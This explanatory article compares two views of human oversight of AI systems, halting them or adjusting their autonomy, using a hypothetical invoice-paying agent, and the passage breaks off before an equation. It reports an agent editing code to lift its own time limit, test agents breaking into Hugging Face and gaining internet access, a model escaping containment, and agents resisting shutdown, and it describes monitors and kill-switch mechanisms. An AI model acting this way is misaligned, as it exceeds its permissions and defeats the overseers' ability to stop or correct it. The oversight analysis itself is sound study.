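# Stopping AI systems or adjusting their autonomy: two views of human oversight

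## What overseeing an AI system means, and two views of its purpose

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the arrangements by which people watch an AI system, judge what it does, and can change or stop it. Most frameworks for governing AI call for it, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. People agree much less on what oversight is for. Some hold that its core is the power to halt or slow a system. Others hold that its core is deciding how much a system may do alone, and revising that decision as evidence about the system accumulates. These views lead to different designs and different laws, which matters in practice now that companies deploy AI systems that change files and move money.

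### A system that pays invoices

Suppose a company buys from several hundred suppliers and has an AI system pay them. The system reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, and pays the supplier from the company's bank account. Much of this is routine, but the system sometimes has to judge whether an invoice for 103 units against an order for 100 is a mistake, or whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine.

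The finance manager responsible for the system can oversee it in several ways. She can have it hold every payment until she approves it, but this saves little work, because she must check each invoice much as a clerk would. She can let it pay on its own while she watches the transactions and interrupts when something looks wrong, which works only if she notices in time. She can leave it alone for a month and then audit what it paid. By then the money has gone, so the audit can remedy a wrong payment only if the bank or the supplier returns the money. She can change the system's limits, such as by lowering the largest payment it may make from €5,000 to €500. Or she can switch it off by revoking its access to the bank, which leaves invoices unpaid and possibly a batch of payments half-finished.

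Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, sort oversight by when it happens: steering before the system starts, monitoring while it runs, and auditing afterwards. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI coding tools on ordinary research tasks. Their main complaint is that builders give users ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, approval prompts and undo options, and then treat the user as the safety mechanism. A pause button is of little use to a finance manager who cannot tell what the system has already paid, or why. Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs to understand well enough what the system can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene before a small divergence becomes a serious failure.

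### Agents, autonomy and scope

The invoice system is an AI agent, which means it uses tools and accounts to pursue a task over several steps with limited supervision. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe the move to agents as a shift from systems that answer to systems that act. If a chatbot misreads an invoice, it misinforms its user, but an agent that makes the same mistake pays the wrong sum.

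Passi and Singh point out that people who use an agent hand over discretion as well as labour. The manager states a goal, and the agent turns it into a plan and carries it out with its tools. At each step it can depart from what she meant. Their example is the AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its testers had capped how long experiments could run. When an experiment exceeded the cap, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The testers would have wanted it to make the experiment faster.

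An agent's autonomy is what it may do without a person's approval at the time, which is separate from what it is able to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties an agent's "allowed autonomy level" to how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for it, so a company can give a very able agent very little autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes capability from justified authority, and adds that authority can become inappropriate even when the agent has not changed. For example, if criminals start sending the company invoices with forged bank details, a €5,000 payment limit that was sensible in March may be too high in April.

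Scope is the set of tasks, resources and actions that the company authorises for the agent. It differs from autonomy because an action within scope can still need approval. For example, the company might put all supplier payments up to €50,000 within scope, let the agent make those below €5,000 without approval, and require the manager's consent for the rest. Payroll would be outside the agent's scope, so the manager should never see an approval prompt for it.

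### In, on and out of the loop

Designers often describe these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human in the loop approves each action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system act and can intervene. When people are out of the loop, nobody watches the system as it acts, and people learn what it did only if they check afterwards.

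Usage of these labels varies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) counts giving feedback and labelling data as work in the loop, along with validating outputs and making decisions. Baum and colleagues report a newer label, the human "over the loop", for someone who sets the system's goals and constraints. A manager who sets the payment limit and goes on holiday is over the loop for payments as a whole but out of the loop for each one. She may also be in the loop for large payments and on it for medium-sized ones. The labels therefore fit particular decisions better than whole systems.

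Having a person in the loop does not guarantee that anyone is exercising judgement, because that person's only task may be to approve what the computer has already decided. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is about a further complication with agents, which is that the user is often also the overseer. For example, a manager who wants her invoices finished by Friday also has to stop and check them.

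### Control and oversight

Policy documents often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the two words and proposed a distinction. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures before or during a system's operation. Oversight either takes place after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them, and give people reasons to prevent future ones. They group both under "supervision", which roughly matches the broad sense of oversight.

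In the invoice case, a payment limit that the bank's software enforces and the manager's approval of a single payment are both forms of control. The monthly audit is oversight, and so is the finance committee's decision about what the limit should be, even though the committee makes it before the agent pays anything.

Oversight and control depend on each other. An alarm that flags an odd payment counts as oversight in this scheme, but it prevents nothing unless someone can then block the payment, which is control. Limits that people set in advance cover only the failures someone thought to describe, so people have to keep watching for the rest. The distinction between oversight and control also depends on what counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. A company can describe the inspector as overseeing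 the line or as a human in the loop of a single larger system. Manheim and Homewood mainly ask that the company state which method it relies on and how that method achieves its purpose.

They also quote an older definition of control from the management literature, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Termination is one of the four powers listed, and the dispute about the purpose of oversight is largely about whether it deserves a special place among them.

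### The stopping view and the delegation view

The stopping view holds that oversight is essentially the power to halt or slow a system. Everything else an overseer does serves that power. The manager watches the agent to know when to stop it, and audits it to learn whether she should have stopped it sooner. Some supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, state this view plainly. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI urges Congress to ensure that "humans remain the ones who can say stop", and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says that "Advanced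 AI models should never be deployed without a reliable off switch."

The delegation view holds that oversight is fundamentally about granting autonomy, then widening or narrowing it as the evidence changes. It treats switching an agent off as the lowest level of autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the aim as "not to eliminate autonomy, but to enable useful autonomy", while people keep checking that current evidence, operating conditions and the organisation's tolerance for risk still justify the agent's authority. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) similarly describes the central problem as deciding how much autonomy to grant, which evidence should set the level of trust, and when people need to intervene. On this view, the finance manager does her most important overseeing when she reads three months of payment records and decides whether to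 raise or lower the limit.

Most advocates would state these two views less starkly, and each side can accept the other's methods. Carson's sentence states a necessary condition that someone who holds the delegation view could accept. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the same bill, says that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", which treats the off switch as a means to wider use. Writers who favor delegation want authority withdrawn when the evidence no longer supports it.

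The two views disagree about companies that can either stop an agent quickly or keep its limits up to date, but not both. Suppose anyone in one company's finance department can cut the agent off from the bank within a second, but nobody has reviewed its limits since it started. At a second company, the manager reviews the agent's record every month and adjusts its limits accordingly, but cutting it off takes a call to the software vendor and most of a day. Someone who holds the stopping view would say the second company barely oversees its agent, despite the monthly reviews. Someone who holds the delegation view would say this of the first company, because it can stop its agent but doesn't know whether the agent has too much autonomy.

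Some writers fit neither description well. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) treats stopping a system as a subject separate from oversight, with its own questions of authority and evidence. He argues that a stop is narrower than oversight because it is a fail-safe for when the ordinary safeguards have failed, but also broader because a machine can stop itself without human involvement or override the human, as some flight-control systems do.

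Baum and colleagues are closer to the delegation view. They imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Reviewing every message would defeat the agent's purpose, and periodically checking overall patterns would be too coarse to protect what she cares about, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. They propose that she set out the agent's rules, constraints and values before it starts, and revise them after inspecting what it did. The rules include conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her, so their scheme still includes intervention during the run. They describe the two modes as complementary.

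### What there is to halt

Stopping AI can mean stopping a single action, a deployed system, or the development of new systems. The finance manager stops an action when she blocks one payment but lets the agent go on to the next invoice, and she stops a deployed system when she cuts off the agent's access to the bank.

Developers and governments can halt deployed systems on a much larger scale. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages, finishing on July 1. A company that had built its invoice agent on Fable 5 would have lost the agent overnight, even if it had been paying the bills correctly.

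Halting or slowing AI development is different from stopping a system already in operation. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. In November the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human participation. It also asked for a guarantee that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", which could mean stopping the system or correcting it. Perez observes that the proposals to pace development do not settle how to stop a system that is already running. Nor does a company that switches off its invoice agent prevent a laboratory from training the next model.

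The harm from a mistaken halt varies just as widely. Blocking a legitimate payment may lead to a late fee and an annoyed supplier. Withdrawing a model can interrupt the work of many people who had no part in the dispute. An argument for a power to stop one of these things therefore needs further support before it can justify a power to stop another.

### Two lineages

The delegation view draws heavily on engineering. From the 1970s on, Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied supervisory control, in which a person supervises a computer that operates a machine. Baum and colleagues summarise the supervisor's five functions in Sheridan's account: to plan the task, teach the computer the plan, monitor its work, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. They argue that monitoring gets harder as automation increases, so more of the supervisor's work moves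 to planning before a run and learning after it. Engineers also developed adjustable autonomy, meaning designs in which a person, the system itself or a rule can raise or lower the system's autonomy during use. The stopping view draws more on alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Writers in that field noticed that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because continuing to run helps it reach that goal. They have therefore looked for ways to build in corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction, restriction and shutdown by its legitimate overseers. The division is loose, since Sheridan's list includes intervention and engineers fitted emergency stops long before people worried about AI. But those earlier engineers could assume that the machine was passive. A train, as Perez puts it, resists stopping only through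 momentum, while a sufficiently capable agent can work out how its stopping mechanism operates and act to defeat it.

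## What it takes to stop an AI system

A halt ends or suspends an AI system's operation, or one of its activities. Switching an invoice agent off for good is a halt, and so is suspending its payments for an hour while it continues to read invoices. People also use "stop" for interventions that are not halts. A veto rejects a single decision before it takes effect. An override replaces the system's decision with a person's. A rollback undoes something the system has already done, and a reduction of permissions narrows what it may do afterward.

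The finance manager vetoes a payment when she refuses to approve it, and overrides the agent when she has it pay for 100 units instead of 103. She rolls a payment back when she gets the supplier to return the money, and reduces the agent's permissions when she lowers its payment limit. The agent keeps working in all four cases. The categories overlap in borderline cases, since a payment limit of zero reduces the agent's permissions and also halts all payments.

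In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) ranks these interventions by the mental effort they require, using a self-parking car as an example. A driver who sees small children approaching can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll over the roots of a tree, she can take the wheel or make the car turn back sooner than it otherwise would. Pausing takes the least effort because she only has to see that something is wrong, not work out what the car should do instead.

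### Safe states

Pausing an AI system is easy only if the system does no harm while halted, a condition engineers call a safe state. A parking car reaches a safe state as soon as it stops, but many systems have to keep operating for a while first. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid gives the example of a self-driving car, which may need tens of seconds to pull over to the roadside. A ship may need several days to reach port. McDermid considers such systems the hardest to approve, because their makers must show that the systems can still operate safely when part of them has failed.

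IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on so that it can restart quickly. Revoking the invoice agent's access to the bank in the middle of a batch would resemble category 0. Letting it finish the batch before revoking its access would resemble category 1, and letting it finish and then wait with its access intact would resemble category 2.

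A system at rest can still be dangerous. Perez describes a freight train carrying crude oil, which its engineer parked for the night in July 2013 on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut down the engine. The air brakes then slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, causing a fire and explosions that killed 47 people. Shutting down the engine was reasonable in itself, but it removed part of what was holding the train.

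### What a stop has to settle

Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping an AI system sound like a matter of installing the right device. He argues that people designing any arrangement for stopping a system have to answer four questions. What can people technically interrupt, how quickly, and with what side effects? Who may interrupt it, and over whose objection? What evidence is enough to justify interrupting it? And whose knowledge counts when people initiate, confirm or contest a stop?

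The US government's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, shows that the answers to these questions can differ. Nobody doubted that Anthropic could cut off access. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. As evidence, the government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, which Anthropic said was narrow and already known. Perez sees the main disagreement as who should have the final word on whether the models were safe.

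Authority to stop a system is of little use if the system cannot verify who holds it. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. If an invoice agent halts for anyone who claims to be the finance manager, a competitor could easily disrupt the company.

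The evidence people use to decide whether to intervene can also depend on the system itself. McDermid advises that people who may have to intervene should have sources of knowledge independent of the system. The finance manager should therefore check the bank's records before relying on the agent's account of what it has paid.

### From escalators to AI agents

Perez compares four stopping problems, or "paradigms", illustrated by the escalator, the process plant, the railway and the AI agent. On an escalator, the hazard is visible, anyone present may press the stop button, and stopping is generally safe. Even so, people might not press it. Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes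 without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference, but the machine and its button were the same both times. Making a button prominent can also be risky, and Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall.

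Trained operators shut down a process plant, such as a refinery, in a set order, because it holds chemicals under heat and pressure and an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Automatic systems help by acting when a measurement crosses a threshold. The person who notices a danger may not have the authority to order a shutdown. In California's refineries, any employee may recommend one, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order it. Signs of danger are also harder to interpret than on an escalator. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms sounded in the control room, but the staff attributed them to a familiar fault. The chemical release killed four workers.

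Stopping a train also requires coordination, because it changes what the trains behind it can safely do. Under London's Metropolitan Railway rules of 1898, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. This can confuse passengers. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track after seeing no response.

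Perez argues that AI agents combine these difficulties. An agent's work runs through models, tools and accounts that belong to different organisations. Stopping it may require a particular order of steps, proof that the person giving the command has the authority to do so, and cooperation between companies. The agent may also resist being stopped, unlike an escalator or a refinery. Perez presents the paradigms in order of increasing difficulty, but he allows that the plant and the railway are hard in different ways and that neither is harder than the other.

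### Where an agent can be halted

An AI model acts on the world through other software. In Perez's example, a model asked to send an email produces only a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends it. Likewise, the model in the invoice agent produces an instruction to pay a supplier, and a program that holds the bank credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open the account) carries it out. Because that program is ordinary software, people can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces next.

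The company can halt its agent this way without the model's cooperation, but only if it knows every program and credential through which the model acts. If a second program holds a copy of the bank credentials, the agent can still make payments after the company shuts down the first.

Someone could also intervene at points further from the company. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several "intervention levels", from the software that lets an AI system act down to the hardware it runs on. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown but may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. Each level allows both narrow and blunt actions. On a network, for instance, someone could block one address or disconnect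 many. The table applies this scheme to the invoice agent.

| Where to halt | Who could do it | Narrow action | Blunt action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer that serves it | Refuse one customer's requests | Withdraw the model from everyone |
| Program that runs the model | The company or its software vendor | End one session | Shut down the program |
| Credentials | The company or its bank | Revoke the agent's access | Freeze the company's account |
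| Network | The company's network staff or internet provider | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses |
| Cloud | The cloud provider | Stop one virtual machine | Suspend the customer's whole account |
| Chips | The data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the data centre |

The blunt actions reach more of what an agent might be using, but they also harm people who have nothing to do with it. Freezing the company's bank account would stop payroll as well as the agent's payments. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that will end the incident. If a malicious customer is misusing a commercial model, blocking their access may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped from a closed environment without its developer's knowledge may take several broader measures, which different owners would have to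 coordinate. Whoever orders the stop therefore needs to know where the incident originates, who owns the relevant mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check that the stop has worked.

Companies already sell tools for some of these levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get around them.

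### Halting the invoice agent

Suppose the finance manager notices that the agent has just paid an invoice into a bank account she does not recognise. She revokes its access to the bank at once, but the bank has already accepted twenty-two of the forty payments in the agent's current batch.

Revoking the agent's access does not recall the twenty-two payments already sent. The manager has to ask the bank to cancel any she doubts, an attempted rollback that may come too late. The other eighteen have not gone out, but the program that runs the agent may treat the bank's refusals as temporary errors and try again every ten minutes. If somebody restores the agent's access on Monday without clearing the queued payments, all eighteen will go out, including any to the suspicious account.

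The agent may also have started sub-agents to handle parts of its task. Suppose one of them answers suppliers' questions through the company's email. It does not use the bank, so it keeps working, and it may tell a supplier that a payment is on its way when the manager has just blocked that payment.

The company's ledger is also incomplete. The agent records each payment after the bank accepts it, and it lost its access before recording the last two. Those invoices still appear as unpaid, so a clerk who takes over that afternoon could easily pay them again.

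If the agent had finished the batch before losing its access, its records would have been complete and nothing would have been waiting to retry. But it would also have sent eighteen more payments, some perhaps to a fraudster. An immediate stop makes sense when the manager suspects fraud, and a controlled stop suits a less urgent problem, such as an agent that files receipts in the wrong folder, but she can choose between them only if the company has built both.

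Perez notes that a halted AI system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to resolve each of these in turn. So even after the invoice agent's access ends, it is not in a safe state until no retry or sub-agent can act on an old instruction and the ledger correctly shows which invoices the company has paid.

Someone then has to decide when the agent may start again. Perez takes aviation as a model. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020 but required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly. The regulator required much more evidence to let the aircraft fly again than to ground them. Similarly, the company could let anyone in the finance department stop the agent but require the manager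 to confirm that the accounts are in order and the fault is fixed before it runs again. Otherwise, a department under pressure to pay its suppliers might switch the agent back on as soon as they complained.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. Agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's monitoring, which used AI, flagged the intrusion. The company's staff fixed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials.

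Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agents they were. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company said it did not know which model was behind the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that the company had reported the incident to the police before it learned that OpenAI was involved. The company first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse its record of the attack, which contained more than 17,000 events. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so Hugging Face's staff used an openly available model on their own machines.

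OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source, but it did not yet know that they had attacked anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents remained active inside OpenAI's network until July 19, when a security alert led staff to begin stopping the test runs. The next day, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public account that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two companies spoke. After Hugging Face did so, the agents kept running elsewhere for at least three more days.

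Knowledge was also divided within OpenAI, where the people deciding whether to restart the tests lacked evidence that colleagues already had. In late May, one team saw an agent gain internet access it should not have had. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of what that team had seen, and OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs.

OpenAI later changed its rule for deciding when to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes automated monitors that aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams must then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so uncertainty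 leads to a pause. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the rule applies to both training runs and evaluations.

Under the rule, an agent could still act for an hour after the monitors first notice something, which is a long time for software that can take thousands of actions. Stopping the agent within an hour would probably have been soon enough in July, since OpenAI found that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. An hour would be far too long for the invoice agent, which could pay hundreds of suppliers in that time. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

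A decision to pause also has to take effect. On September 20, 2026, another internal OpenAI model escaped a restricted training environment, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) explained the mechanism in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). Staff or a monitoring system mark a job as stopped, and the software that runs the model refuses that job's next request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request by default.

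Carrying out the stop takes 35 seconds, far less than the half-hour that responders have to judge an alarm, and OpenAI has begun to remove people from that judgement too. Later in November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reported that OpenAI now pauses a run automatically when its monitors find that a model has reached the live internet. However, OpenAI operates these controls, so a company in Hugging Face's position could still halt only the activity on its own machines. It would have to work out whose agents they were before it could ask anyone to stop the rest.

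## How a system's autonomy can be adjusted

A manager who is unhappy with the invoice agent can keep it running but change how much it does alone. Engineers who studied such changes first ranked the ways a person and a computer can share a job, and later built systems whose autonomy rises and falls during use.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known ranking comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Nobody could yet build a robot that would work underwater unaided, so Sheridan and Verplank considered how an operator and a computer might divide the work.

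*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) lists ten levels of autonomy. At level 1, the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. The computer works out the options at level 2, suggests one at level 3, and selects an action at level 4, which the person may or may not take. At level 5, it carries out its selected action if the person approves. At level 6, it tells the person what it is going to do with plenty of time to stop it. At level 7, it does the whole job and then reports what it did. It reports only if asked at level 8, and decides for itself what to report at level 9. At level 10, it also decides whether to do the job at all.

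Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the system does when a person doesn't respond. Suppose the invoice agent sends the manager a list of payments on a day when she is ill and doesn't reply. At level 5 it makes none of the payments, while at level 6 it makes them all. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, which matters a good deal if the manager wants to use the agent's record to revise its limits.

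An agent may read invoices without help but need permission to pay them, so a single number cannot describe its autonomy. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels of automation separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a company could have its agent collect and match every invoice automatically, recommend what to do about a mismatch, and pay only with approval.

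Parasuraman and colleagues choose a level of automation for each function by first considering how it would affect the person's workload and awareness of what is happening, and whether she would become complacent or lose her skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors could do. Misreading an invoice does little harm if someone catches the mistake before payment, so the company can safely automate reading invoices more fully than paying them.

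Research by Kaber and Endsley suggests that these effects on people are large enough to matter. According to *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, they developed their own ten-level scale and found that people performed best at low to intermediate levels of automation. Higher levels left people less able to recover when the automation failed, while fully manual control worsened performance and workload. In one of the best arrangements, the person and the machine shared the monitoring and planning, and the person made the final decision.

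### Five levels for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents on five levels according to the role the user plays. They treat autonomy as a choice developers make, so the same invoice agent could operate at any level.

| Level | Manager's role | What the invoice agent does | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Finds the matching order and fills in the payment form when she asks | Plans the work and makes every decision |
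| 2 | Collaborator | Handles routine invoices while she handles disputed ones | Edits its plan or takes over any of its work |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and makes the payments, but asks her which suppliers to favour when cash is short | Pauses it and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, except when it is stuck or wants to pay more than €5,000 | Approves or rejects what it brings to her |
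| 5 | Observer | Pays every invoice and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads its log or switches it off |

At level 5, the user's only control is an emergency off switch. Someone who holds the delegation view would say that this user barely oversees the agent, but a supporter of the stopping view could reply that Feng and colleagues keep the off switch even after removing every other control.

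Feng and colleagues think that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions for agents in closed environments and for work so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse. They also worry about level 4, because an approver who has lost interest may agree to anything. A misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could exploit this by gradually persuading the user to approve riskier actions. If the finance manager approves every payment over €5,000 without reading it, her level 4 agent is operating close to level 5.

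### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests before granting the certificate. Other developers could then consult the certificate, which would help a company that combines agents from several suppliers.

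Each certificate would cover an agent with particular components in a particular setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it gave the invoice agent a new tool, such as one for editing supplier records. The issuer could handle minor changes faster. It is less clear whether a wave of forged invoices would count as a change of setting.

To find an agent's level, a tester would first have it attempt a set of tasks with no help. If it failed, the tester would offer approvals, then advice, and then closer involvement until it succeeded. The least involvement it needed to succeed would determine its level. However, the test would give the same level to an agent whose developer made it wait for approval and an agent that isn't good enough to finish alone. A better model could remove the second agent's need for help, so its developer would have to renew the certificate after an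 upgrade.

A certificate would also not show that an agent is safe at its level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers could use an autonomy case to support a separate safety argument, for example by showing that the agent will consult its user before acting. A further question is how good an agent's record must be before its level should be raised.

### What to adjust, and who adjusts it

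A company can also change particular settings without moving its agent to a different level. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three aspects of autonomy, based partly on work by Bradshaw and colleagues. Permissions are the actions a system may take alone, obligations are the tasks people allocate to it, and capabilities include its access to information and to other agents.

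The finance manager changes the invoice agent's permissions when she lowers its payment limit or requires approval for new suppliers. She reduces its obligations when she gives foreign-currency invoices back to a clerk, and its capabilities when she removes its access to suppliers' bank details. She can also make a change temporary, for example by raising the payment limit for the year-end rush and having it drop back automatically in January.

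Changing one setting may achieve little if the others stay the same. Suppose the manager lowers the limit on each payment from €5,000 to €500 but sets no daily limit. The agent can still spend €150,000 by making 300 payments. If she stops it from paying anyone but lets it keep editing bank details, it can still cause a clerk to pay the wrong account.

A person, a fixed rule or the agent itself can make these adjustments. The manager can consider things that nobody wrote down, such as a rumour that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, but she may be asleep when the limit needs to change. A rule that cuts the limit after two failed bank checks works at any hour, but only in circumstances that someone foresaw. The agent may notice that an invoice is odd in a way no rule covers and pass it to the manager.

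Methnani and colleagues use the term "mixed-initiative" for arrangements in which either the person or the system can change the level of autonomy. They note that letting the system start the change can help when its operator is unresponsive or under extreme stress. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (2026) describes a system that learned to reassign tasks and choose levels of autonomy in teams of people and robots. The system outperformed those with fixed autonomy when conditions changed during a mission.

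Letting an agent reduce its own autonomy is usually safer than letting it increase it. The AI Scientist's attempt to extend its own time limit shows why a company might reserve increases for a person. Under that rule, the invoice agent could hand over any decision, but only the manager could raise its limit. The drawback is that someone has to respond to each decision the agent hands over.

### An office assistant that could not wait

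In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California began using software assistants to organise its meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, called Electric Elves. Each user had an agent named Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. Friday tracked its user's location but often could not tell whether she would reach a meeting on time. It could ask her, but each question interrupted her and she might not reply.

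The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while the other people waited in the meeting room, unsure whether to start. The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided for itself. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, and also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from earlier examples. Another user's Friday postponed a meeting almost fifty times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but it did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

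Five minutes was a poor limit partly because reply times varied. Users took about five minutes on average to reply at their desks, an hour when Friday contacted them on a handheld device, and two days when deciding whether to give a presentation. If replies arrive at random with those averages, a five-minute limit runs out before 37% of replies from users at their desks and 92% of replies from users on handhelds.

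### How long to wait for an answer

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a model of "transfer of control", in which an agent passes a decision to a person and may later take it back. The best plan depends on how good the agent's and the person's decisions are likely to be, how soon the person is likely to reply, how much harm a delay would do, and whether the agent can get more time.

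Suppose the invoice agent has a bill for 103 units against an order for 100, and the supplier will not release an urgent delivery until the company pays. On a common scale, the agent's decision is worth 6 and the manager's is worth 10, because she knows whether the company agreed to take the extra units. Her replies arrive at random at a rate of 0.5 an hour, so she takes two hours on average. A delay of *t* hours subtracts 0.25*t*² from the value of the decision, which is 1 after two hours and 4 after four.

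If the agent waits up to *T* hours and then decides for itself, the expected value is:

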